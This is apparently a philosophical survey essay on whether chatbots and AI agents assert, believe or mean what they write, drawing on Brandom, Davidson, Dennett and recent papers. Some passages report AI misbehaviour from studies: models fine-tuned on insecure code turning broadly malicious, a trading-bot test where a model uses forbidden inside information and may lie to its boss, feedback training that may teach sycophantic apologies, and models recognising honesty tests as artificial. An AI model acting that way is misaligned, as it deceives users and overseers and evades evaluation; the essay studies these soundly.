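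Muhammad ran a similar test in 2026 on an answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. He pushed the model to use morally loaded words and stipulated an empirical finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and talked about revising its view, but in his judgement it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". The test covered one answer from one model. A stipulated finding is also an odd challenge, because a careful speaker might accept it for the sake of argument without withdrawing anything.

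Even a good withdrawal may not last beyond the conversation. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, imagines a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, apologises when a user corrects it, and then perhaps makes the same mistake in a new chat. He concludes that no genuine revision took place. That seems too quick, because a person with severe amnesia can change her mind and reason from her new view for an hour, even if she has forgotten it by the next day. For Brandom, a commitment is also a public status, so someone who forgets a promise is still bound by it because other people can hold her to it. The harder problem with a chatbot is whether the next conversation has the same speaker, since otherwise the user has no one to hold to the withdrawal.

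Many chatbots can now save notes from one conversation and use them in another. Leighton argues that a system with this kind of memory retrieves its earlier claims but doesn't own them, since it may repeat or reject them without pressure to resolve the inconsistency. One can test this by giving a system a saved note in which it reached the opposite conclusion. If it notices the conflict unprompted and explains which conclusion was wrong or why the cases differ, it does at least part of what he says is missing.

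### The case for participation

Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can give reasons and ask others for theirs. "The space of reasons" is Sellars's phrase for the realm where people justify what they say. Marchettoni adds that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent a system from being a rational agent. That seems right, since brains are also hard to understand, and we accept people's reasons without inspecting their neurons.

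Brandom gives less support than one might expect to the objection that a chatbot makes the right moves without really playing. Near the end of *Making It Explicit*, he considers how an outsider could interpret a community of strangers as speaking a language. The outsider would have to keep score on the strangers much as they keep score on each other. Brandom doesn't offer a further test, such as looking inside their heads, that the strangers could fail after passing this one.

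Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory also fits how language models work. The theory explains what words are about in terms of inference, substitution and anaphora. For example, one can substitute "the inventor of bifocals" for "Benjamin Franklin" in "Benjamin Franklin walked" and infer "the inventor of bifocals walked", or vice versa, because both expressions pick out the same man. One can also infer "Benjamin Franklin moved" from "Benjamin Franklin walked", but not the reverse, and one-way inferences like this are typical of predicates. Anaphora connects "that book" to a book mentioned earlier, so people can keep talking about the same thing. Brandom treats "that's true" similarly, as a way of taking up a claim that someone has already made.

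According to Arai and Tsugawa, language models learn material inferences directly from text. A model can go from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" without the premise that all apples are fruit. Programmers of older AI systems put the logic in by hand, whereas language models pick it up along with everyday inferences. Brandom also puts material inference before logic. But this parallel concerns how a system comes to make inferences, so it doesn't answer the critics, who object that making inferences isn't the same as being answerable for them.

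They also use language models to answer an old objection from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued that if people infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", this reflects a belief about cows and not the meaning of "brown" or "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way as "all bachelors are unmarried", with nothing to mark one as a fact and the other as a matter of meaning. This reply only weakly supports their view, because nobody labels sentences for children either, and a distinction can exist even if learners have to work it out for themselves.

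Text-only models raise another difficulty. Brandom calls his own view strong inferentialism. It says that inferential role is enough for content, but it includes in that role the circumstances in which people apply a word, such as seeing something red, and the actions that follow. Hyper-inferentialism counts only steps from sentences to other sentences. Arai and Tsugawa accept that text-only models may fit only the hyper version, but say this doesn't affect their analysis because models that also process images could fit the strong one. It still matters for text-only models, because if they have only steps between sentences, they satisfy a theory that Brandom rejects.

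Their most interesting suggestion is that human feedback could be a source of norms. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the score that the reward model gives, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

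This resembles the way adults correct children, but a single score has to represent several norms. A rater may prefer an answer because it is true, because it is polite or because it agrees with her. Leighton explains that when raters prefer answers that admit mistakes, models learn to apologise after a correction. The same training could teach a model to apologise even when the user's correction is wrong. Feedback on whether a conclusion follows from its premises would be closer to what Brandom has in mind, and developers can give it on mathematics problems, for example.

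### Can anyone hold a chatbot responsible?

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that language models do only what regularism describes. As Sambrotta (2026) explains the argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, models conform to good patterns of inference but have mastered only statistical norms about which words follow which. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having undertaken a commitment that she must answer for. On this view, people who adjust a model's weights don't treat the model that way. Sambrotta agrees, and concludes that a chatbot's behaviour, however good, can't establish that it understands what it writes.

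According to Sambrotta (2023), we can hold something responsible only if we can teach it through reward and sanction, and he thinks today's machines can't appreciate either. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from Brandom's view that asserting is an action. They argue that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons, and that machines aren't moral agents.

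Brandom's discussion of sanctions suggests a reply. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others might beat someone who enters without a leaf, or they might bar her from the weekly festival. The second penalty changes what she may do, and it needn't hurt. Similarly, a speaker who makes a bad assertion usually loses her entitlement to the claim, and if it happens often, people stop taking her word for things. Users can impose this penalty on a chatbot whether or not it can suffer.

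Brandom defines commitment and entitlement by what a speaker must defend or withdraw, so on his account a system could lose authority without caring whether people believe it. Caring may well be necessary for blame or punishment to make sense. Brandom also separates sapience, the ability to use concepts, from sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have. Sambrotta reports that many philosophers think sapience requires sentience, though some recent work disputes this. Philosophers who hold that view need an argument for it, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a commitment.

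Leighton takes a position between the two sides. He calls a system norm-sensitive if it tracks norms and adjusts its behaviour when it has violated them. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms apply to it and takes responsibility for its claims. Leighton thinks chatbots are only norm-sensitive, but that this is enough for them to take part in language. In one of his examples, a chatbot answers a question about Paris by listing the Louvre and other sights. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and describes the town's replica Eiffel Tower. The chatbot's outputs can work as claims in the conversation, but the commitments belong to its developers, deployers and users.

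He also thinks a practice like this can make sentences be about the world. If someone says that a train arrives at 3 p.m. and it hasn't come by 3:15, people can no longer rely on the claim, and the speaker should withdraw it or find out what went wrong. On Leighton's minimal account, the sentence is about the train because it is open to this kind of correction. A chatbot's sentence about the train could be open to the same correction, even if the person on the platform has to check it.

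Leighton is less clear about what would make a system norm-responsible. He says that better training won't overcome the gap, but also that his claim is about current systems, not the limits of what artificial systems could achieve. He asks for a system that identifies its earlier reasoning as its own, treats it as a constraint and reconciles any conflicts. A system could gradually come to do these things. If a system did all of them and still wasn't responsible because it lacked self-awareness, then responsibility would depend on something other than the use of language.

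The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, whose view Belshaw summarises in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, compares the outputs of language models to rumours. A rumour arises from a diffuse social process, and people can still interpret it, question it and trace where it came from. The comparison is helpful for a stray piece of generated text, but it fits the quiz conversation less well because a rumour can't answer an objection.

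### Asserting, asserting for someone else, and pretending

People who deny that chatbots assert anything still have to explain how users learn so much from them. Perhaps someone else is asserting things through the chatbot, as a company does through a spokesperson. This fits some cases, such as one in 2024 in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Sambrotta points out that in most conversations with language models, the chatbot isn't clearly speaking for any person or company. When a general-purpose chatbot explains bats to a user, its developer hasn't vouched for the explanation and has probably never seen it.

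He also considers the proposal that chatbots make proto-assertions, as a small child does when she has only partly learned to answer for what she says. He rejects it because he thinks chatbots grasp only statistical norms and lack even a partial grasp of inferential ones. His case against proto-assertion therefore depends on his claim that the norms they grasp are only statistical.

Sambrotta prefers the idea that users are engaged in make-believe. Pretence can convey facts, as Kendall Walton showed. Someone who says that a town is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where the town is. Users might similarly pretend that a chatbot is asserting things, and learn from what it writes. Sambrotta calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but nobody undertakes the commitment.

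However, people who are pretending usually know it and can stop, and many users would be surprised to hear that they were pretending when they asked a chatbot about a train. The account also needs to explain how pretending to hold a chatbot to its word differs from really doing so. A user who demands reasons, points out conflicts and stops relying on a chatbot that can't resolve them already does most of what people do to hold each other to their claims.

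### Whether statistical training rules out norms

The claim that models master only statistical norms is partly a claim about training, so it risks the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Predicting the next word well can require other abilities. The next number after "17 × 24 =" in a reliable textbook is 408. A model can sometimes reproduce a memorized answer, but it will do better on problems that weren't in its training data if it can multiply.

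To see whether a model is following its premises or just common word patterns, we can ask questions where the two lead to different answers. Suppose a user describes an imaginary island where all bats are birds and all birds have feathers, then asks whether the island's bats have fur or feathers. "Bats" goes with "fur" in most writing, but the premises imply feathers. Today's chatbots easily answer questions like this correctly. A critic can say that they are only conforming to a more abstract pattern, but we could describe a person's correct answer in the same way. The objection is then Brandom's general point that no regularity in behaviour, whether a person's or a statistical model's, amounts to a norm.

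Critics who rely on Wittgenstein can't easily appeal instead to how a model works internally. Sambrotta argued in 2023 that following a rule doesn't depend on what is in the mind, and that computers would have to qualify as language users independently of their internal states. If so, the statistics stored in a model's weights can't disqualify it as a language user. Training is still useful evidence, since a model that learned from raters who like agreement may well give up its claims when a user objects, but we can test for that directly.

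Brandom discussed AI in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), long before today's chatbots. He asked whether an algorithm could produce the ability to talk by combining simpler abilities that a creature without language could have. He doubted it, because any new belief might bear on any other, and a speaker has to know which changes to ignore. In an example from Fodor, every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on. Switching on the fridge changes a property of everything, but nobody needs to revise their beliefs about Mars. Brandom argued that only a creature with language could pick out such properties, and so only such a creature could have the ability to ignore them.

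Brandom thought that people learn to talk through training, in which a pupil tries something, a teacher responds, and the pupil gradually gains a new ability. He doubted that an algorithm could produce the same result from abilities that don't already require language. Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. Developers train them, but the trained model runs as a very long series of additions and multiplications, which a machine can do without having a language. If a model can really talk, Brandom's doubt was mistaken. If he was right, models should fail somewhere in updating what they accept. A system can easily ignore irrelevant changes, such as which particles count as fridgeons, if it never considers them. Noticing when a small change does matter is harder, as when a user mentions an overnight power cut and later asks for a recipe to use up the fish in the fridge,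 which may have spoiled.

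## Content as the best interpretation of behaviour

The power cut matters to the fish recipe because the user wants dinner and doesn't want to be ill. We need desires as well as beliefs to explain nearly anything people do, and a single action seldom reveals which beliefs and desires they have. A woman who takes an umbrella to work may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sunshine and want to return it to a colleague. Interpretationists think we can only assign beliefs and desires together, by looking for the combination that makes a lot of behaviour rational. Most of them add that having a belief is just being interpretable in this way.

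### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know, with no dictionary or bilingual friend. He called her task radical interpretation. She can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when rain is falling near him, and hardly ever otherwise. Whether he holds it true depends on what the sentence means and what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. But if she assumes that he is usually right about the weather, she can conclude that the sentence means it is raining.

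Davidson thought that interpreters have to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, an assumption called the principle of charity. Without it, an interpreter could take a German speaker's "Es regnet" to mean that the sun is shining, as long as the speaker was always wrong about the sun. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and he held the same about belief. Using the principle of charity, an interpreter can quickly conclude that a chatbot's word "mammal" means mammal, because most other readings would make most of its answers about mammals false.

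In 1974 David Lewis asked how to work out, from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Another is that they should be the ones someone with his life history ought to have, which allows for reasonable mistakes. If everyone Karl met told him that bats were birds, he should probably believe it. Similarly, a chatbot that names last year's prime minister as the current one may have made the mistake we would expect given its training text. But this second constraint makes Lewis's criterion depend on more than use, since two systems with the same dispositions could have learned from different evidence.

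Daniel Dennett pointed out that one could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code, but that it is usually far easier to assume the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out the best move. He called this the intentional stance, and held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett included animals and chess programs, whereas Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs.

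### How good the predictions have to be

The condition that Smolin and Wilder quote from Goldstein and Lederman is close to Dennett's, but it leaves open what counts as predicting a system's actions "sufficiently well". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that a good interpretation has to be accurate, powerful and tractable. Accuracy isn't enough, because the hypothesis that a chatbot wants to write whatever it writes is never wrong but gives no predictions. Attributing a separate desire for every possible prompt would give predictions, but the list of desires would be no easier to use than a record of the outputs.

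Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Lederman think a model as a whole fails this test, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. The beliefs would have to belong to something narrower, such as the model in a single conversation.

A pure interpretationist requires no further condition, and so risks crediting thermometers with beliefs. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, Dennett avoids this by counting a system as a believer only if attributing beliefs and desires to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test because anyone who knows that mercury expands when it warms up can predict everything it does. Chatbots pass easily. Their weights fix the probability of every output, but nobody could predict a reply by doing billions of multiplications by hand, while a user who supposes "it thinks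 I meant the animal" can predict the next several paragraphs.

Some philosophers add a requirement that is harder to meet. They say the behaviour must come from a suitable inner process, which rules out a machine that just looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. With this requirement, the criterion is no longer based purely on use, whereas Dennett's condition concerns only which explanation of the behaviour works best.

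One can also use the method without accepting the theory behind it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A chatbot quasi-believes that bats are mammals if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. This leaves open whether the chatbot also has a real belief.

Interpretation may even give a model content that it couldn't have copied from anyone. Millière and Buckner discuss chatbots that make up names for things they have created, such as parts of a picture built from keyboard characters. Nobody had used the name that way before, so the chatbot can't have inherited the name's reference from human writers. One proposal is that if the best explanation of the chatbot's behaviour is that it intends the name for that part of the picture, it has that intention and the name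 refers to that part.

### Dispositions with and without experience

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of dispositions. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will go there when she wants milk, will conclude that she needn't buy any, and will feel surprised if she finds none. Narrow dispositionalists count only dispositions to act and to think. Wide dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, like the feeling of surprise.

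Robert Stalnaker's narrow version defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone wants something if she tends to do what would get it for her if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to do what would get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true. So Stalnaker also has to assign beliefs and desires together, and his view comes very close to interpretationism.

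Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are language models connected to a program that stores their observations and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short biography. The program logs what the resident sees, and a language model rates the entries for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident's biography included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into her plans.

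Interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism both imply that the AI party planner wanted to hold a party. If we don't attribute that desire to her, her conversations are a long list with little to connect them. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent that acts and reasons in the right ways but has no conscious experiences is a borderline case of a believer. On a hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If that theory is right and AI systems can't be conscious, she had no desires.

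Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow theories because people can apparently act out of duty without pleasure, and because we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. The alien case is persuasive about how we would find out that the aliens had beliefs, but it doesn't settle what belief is. A wide dispositionalist can say that we would take the aliens to be conscious as soon as we took them to be believers.

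They suggest that the best candidate for a Smallville agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. But if the model always rates a sentence as unimportant, the program may never use it in a plan. On a dispositional view, the agent then wouldn't believe what the sentence says, even though anyone could open the file and read it, because the sentence matters only through its effect on what the agent does. Representationalists look for beliefs inside a system, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that some researchers are now searching language models for internal states that could be beliefs.

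The programmers supplied the goal of holding a party, and Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin thinks this matters. He allows that many systems built on language models are agents, because they learn to choose outputs that help them reach a goal. He reserves "desire" for goals that a system uses in practical reasoning and that belong to a coherent set acquired through learning. An interpretationist can reply that people also take on goals because someone asks them to. But this reply is stronger for a goal that persists despite obstacles and competes with other goals than for one that disappears when a programmer deletes a line from the biography.

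### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans, and they try to show this without any theory of what beliefs and desires are. Their first premise is an everyday observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Their second premise is that abilities like these come in a network:

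- Anything that understands questions in English knows what the words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and believes what it knows.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They offer these links as strong evidence, not as an account of what belief or action consists in. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to doubt that he is the killer. Similarly, they argue, a thought experiment about a mindless system that talks like a person shows only that our evidence could mislead us, which we already knew.

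Cappelen and Dever defend the observation by pointing out how good people are at detecting minds. They say we don't confuse people with refrigerators, and if pressed, they would put our reliability at well over 99%. They think even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it wrote "this is ridiculous" after four sentences.

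Success with refrigerators is the wrong kind of success, however. Let M be the claim that a system has a mind, and J the fact that people judge that it has one after talking to it at length. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M | J) / P(not M | J) = [P(J | M) / P(J | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)].

For a chatbot, the relevant probability is P(J | not M) among systems that converse fluently. If people go by fluency, they will nearly always judge that such a system has a mind, whether or not it does. Both probabilities in the first fraction are then close to 1, so the judgement is hardly any evidence of a mind. We can't find out whether this is so from judgements about refrigerators, which don't converse, or about ELIZA, which wasn't fluent enough.

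Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we detect people, who happen to have minds, rather than minds themselves. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on bodies, but in fiction the author decides who has a mind, so our judgements about fictional creatures can't show how accurate we are about real ones. Interpretationists don't have this problem, because they don't treat interpretable behaviour as a sign of something further, but they need the theory of belief that Cappelen and Dever hoped to avoid.

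A different objection applies to the step from answers to knowledge. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They say that Adam can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, and that he would also have to reject exams, since teachers use answers to find out what students know.

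But a pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to varied questions about arithmetic, and few people think it knows or believes anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions and so doesn't really answer them. In that case, "ChatGPT answered my question" is a much less simple observation than it seemed. Everyone agrees that ChatGPT answers questions in the sense that a calculator does, but this doesn't imply that it believes its answers, and a sceptic will deny that it answers in any richer sense. Cappelen and Dever do argue separately that people who talk this way about ChatGPT are speaking neither loosely nor in pretence.

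Their other observations better support attributing beliefs to ChatGPT. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user explains that it was Gareth Evans, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. It can also edit an essay or plan a weekend in Paris. A calculator does none of this, and the more varied a system's behaviour is, the harder it is to predict without attributing beliefs to the system.

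They also warn against taking poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children have minds even though they make things up and give irrelevant answers, and aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to deny that we have minds just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a few blunders show that a model has no beliefs at all, but mistakes can still count against attributing a particular belief. If a chatbot named Lyon as the capital of France half the time, the hypothesis that it believes the capital is Paris would predict its answers badly.

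The links from action to intentions and goals show at most that ChatGPT has some goal when it writes "Paris", not which goal it has. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever take ChatGPT to mean what it says but don't explore what its communicative intentions could be.

### Why did the agent book that flight?

Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that if a person wrote what a language model writes, we would assume that she wanted to give a cooperative response and believed her words expressed one. Frankish asks whether the same is true of a model and, if so, which beliefs and desires motivate it.

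Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on Friday, and mentions that she has a suitcase. The agent searches several sites, rejects a cheap fare with a stop in Madrid and another that doesn't include luggage, and buys a ticket for £140. We could say that it wants to help her, that it wants to predict text, or that it is playing a character who wants to help.

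The hypothesis that the agent wants to help her predicts nearly every step, as long as we also credit the agent with beliefs about fares and luggage. This hypothesis also predicts what the agent would do in cases that haven't come up. If the price rose to £400 at the checkout, the agent should stop and look again, or ask her.

Millière and Buckner report that Dung (2024), who treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, counts accurate text prediction among the objectives that language models pursue. But it is hard to say what desire this text-prediction reading attributes to the agent. If the agent wants to write whatever is likely by its own probabilities, it wants to do what it is likely to do, which would be true of anything. If it wants to write what is likely by the standards of its pretraining data, it is doing badly, because post-training has made it write much less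 like the average web page.

The agent might instead want its predictions to come true. Then it should prefer conversations that are easy to predict, and it could produce one by repeating a single word. An agent comparing baggage rules isn't doing that. A defender of this hypothesis could reply that the agent believes the most likely text is one in which a competent assistant books the right flight. But to predict the agent's behaviour this way, we first have to work out what a competent assistant would do, and the supposed desire to predict text adds nothing to the prediction.

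The three readings lead us to expect different things in unusual situations:

| Situation | It wants to help | It wants its predictions to come true | It plays the character that the context sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare jumps to £400 at the checkout | It stops and looks again | It has no reason to stop | It stops, as a good assistant would |
| It could repeat one word for ever | It has no reason to | It does so | It doesn't, unless the character would |
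| A system prompt describes a careless travel agent | It may joke about losing the passport, but books the right date | Nothing definite | It may book the wrong date |

Only the last row separates helping from playing a helper. Smith and colleagues provide some evidence about how models treat such roles. They gave Google's Gemini models system prompts from MASK, an honesty test, which put the model in invented situations. When they then said "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it nearly always dropped the role and said it was Gemini. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They suggest that the plain statement may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than giving it a part to play.

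This lets an interpretationist make sense of "playing a character". An actor differs from the man he plays because he has other desires, which would show in his behaviour if a fire alarm went off. Gemini plays a role in a similar way in a MASK scenario, since it drops the role when asked. It then returns to its ordinary assistant character, and this experiment revealed no other set of desires behind that character. If none ever shows, it is unclear what it adds to say that Gemini is "only playing" the assistant.

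Beckmann and Butlin describe some evidence that characters are more than labels for separate habits. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became broadly malicious in contexts unrelated to code. If the training had only taught them a bad coding habit, we would expect them to behave normally in other tasks, such as booking flights. The result makes more sense if the training moved the models towards a different character. But we could equally say that the models' desires changed all at once. We can conclude from the experiment that a model's desires tend to change together, but not whether they belong to the model or to a character it plays.

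Interpretationists disagree about what to do when two readings fit equally well. Davidson compared some such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. Lewis wrote that if his constraints were proved to allow two perfect but really different solutions, this would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Davidson's attitude seems better for the flight. A user who knows when the agent will stop, ask or give up has everything she needs from either reading. She should worry about the difference only if some prompts would make the character careless with her money.

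### When saying is the only doing

People's actions help us to interpret their words. If Ana says that the ice on a lake will bear her weight, but walks all the way round the shore, we doubt that she believes it. A chatbot that says the ice is safe has no lake to cross. In pure conversation, what it says is all it does, and very different interpretations can lead to the same words:

believes that the ice is safe + wants to inform → "The ice is safe"

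believes that the ice is unsafe + wants to mislead → "The ice is safe"

Smith and colleagues think that attributing beliefs and intentions to models is particularly difficult in simple conversations because of how models differ from animals. Follow-up questions can help. In one of their examples, a user tells the model Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a question about viruses will help him make a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. A liar wouldn't admit this, so Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma was trying both to refuse and to follow the single-letter instruction. But they point out that a model sustaining a lie would also lie in its follow-up answers.

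Conversation has a partial counterpart to Ana's walk, because a chatbot can rely on a claim as well as assert it. If it says that a certain mushroom is edible but leaves it out of every recipe, even when the user asks for wild mushrooms, its recipes count against its assertion. But the chatbot loses nothing by writing a recipe, and a deceptive system could include the mushroom to mislead the user.

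Agents give us more to check because they act as well as talk. If the booking agent says that it compared all the direct flights, its browsing history shows which pages it opened. If it says that it chose the cheapest fare but it bought a more expensive one, the purchase counts against what it said, much as Ana's walk does. The agent may have lied, however, or it may have misread the price, and we would have to vary the fares to find out which.

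Most tests of this kind take place in invented situations. In one that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model acts as a trading bot and gets a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information. A denial would contradict what the model did, but the trade and the boss exist only in the test, so the model may be lying to its boss or may have taken the prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest trader. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would be likely to meet the MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no, and all but one of the models rated most sets of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users.

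Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive. For an agent that books flights, real bookings would be better evidence than invented trades, but buying a hundred tickets to see how it responds to fare changes would be expensive. Developers can use a copy of the booking site instead, if the agent behaves there as it does on the real one. They can check this for actions it takes on both sites. If it reads the baggage rules before 95% of real purchases but only 60% of simulated ones, its behaviour on the copy is a poor guide to what it wants when it spends real money.

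## Views on which use is not enough

Some philosophers think that no amount of behaviour could settle what an AI system's words mean. In their view, content also depends on something else, such as the speaker's intentions, where the words came from, or what training shaped the system's internal states to do. If they are right, two systems could give the same answers in every possible conversation even though only one of them meant anything.

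Use-based criteria have trouble with mistakes because they have to specify which parts of a speaker's behaviour don't count towards what her words mean. A rival view should better explain how a speaker can be wrong, and why her word keeps the same meaning when she uses it differently on different days.

### Two kinds of bat

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are necessary. They start with Sita, who mistakes a sports bat in a window for the animal. In their first variation, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but doesn't know which kind. She can still report that someone said so, and what she reports depends on that speaker's intention. In their second, she sees the object herself and is sure that it is one of the two kinds of bat, but can't tell which. It would be very odd for her to announce that a bat is stuck in the window, because she has neither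 meaning in mind.

Many sentences have similar gaps. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if we compare him with other five-year-olds, but false if we compare him with people in general. Hattangadi and Schoubye think that if a chatbot wrote these sentences without intending a particular reading, there would be no fact about what it had said. They extend the argument to all words, since any string could belong to countless possible languages and a speaker has to pick out one of them. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

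They allow that a speaker can intend a meaning without consciously choosing it. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal. A chatbot could therefore have an implicit intention if something inside it played the same role as Sita's concept. They argue that nothing does, because a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

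That is true only of the first step. A language model begins by looking up a stored vector for each token, and the stored vector for "bat" is indeed always the same. But as Millière and Buckner explain, this vector is generic, and each layer of the network then refines it using the context. Leaving out some details, a layer computes

new vector for "bat" = a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + … + aₙVxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the current vectors of the tokens in the text, "bat" included, and V is a matrix that training adjusts. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and tokens that matter more to "bat" get larger ones.

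Suppose, unrealistically, that vectors have just two numbers, one for animals and one for sport, and that V changes nothing. "Bat" starts at (1, 1), "cave" at (3, 0) and "umpire" at (0, 3). If "bat" and "cave" get equal weight, the new vector for "bat" is (2, 0.5). With "umpire" in place of "cave", it is (0.5, 2). *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) uses "bank" to make the same contrast between language models and older systems such as Word2vec, which gave a word one vector for all its meanings. Hattangadi and Schoubye's description fits Word2vec, but not the systems behind today's chatbots.

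Chatbots update a token's vector using only the text before it. If a conversation opens with "A bat is stuck in the window", the vector for "bat" can't reflect the window, though the vectors of later words can reflect both. When a chatbot writes "bat" itself, the choice comes from its processing of the earlier text. That processing differs between a conversation about flying mammals and one about cricket, and the chatbot goes on to mention wings in the first and willow in the second. A state that leads to "bat" and then to "wings" is a good candidate for an implicit intention on Hattangadi and Schoubye's own account. Researchers could test this by swapping the states between the two conversations and checking whether the mentions of wings and willow swap too.

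Hattangadi and Schoubye also argue that vectors could stand for anything, since the same kind of network can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. But we could say the same of the cells in Sita's brain. Their argument relies on her having a concept that means the animal, but doesn't explain what gives the concept that meaning. For her intention to explain how her sentence can be false, her concept must already be about animals, and must stay about animals when she applies it to a piece of sports equipment. So the problem of error arises again for her concept.

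Views on which use is not enough must still explain why chatbots seem to make sense. One answer is that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, the reader assumes that the word refers to the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. We could do the same with a trail in the sand that an ant accidentally left in the shape of a sentence. However, this explains only how the reader picks a meaning. It doesn't explain why the chatbot, unlike the ant's trail, can answer further questions in ways that fit that meaning. If she asks what bats eat, for example, it will probably say insects.

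### Words with a history

The best-known case against meaning in language models is the argument from form behind Bender and Koller's octopus. A model trained only on text receives only strings of symbols, and they argued that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod). In their story, the octopus eventually cuts the cable carrying messages between two people and replies to them itself. They predicted that it would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The prediction has therefore fared badly, but a defender can still say that even an octopus that answered perfectly would have no connection to coconuts.

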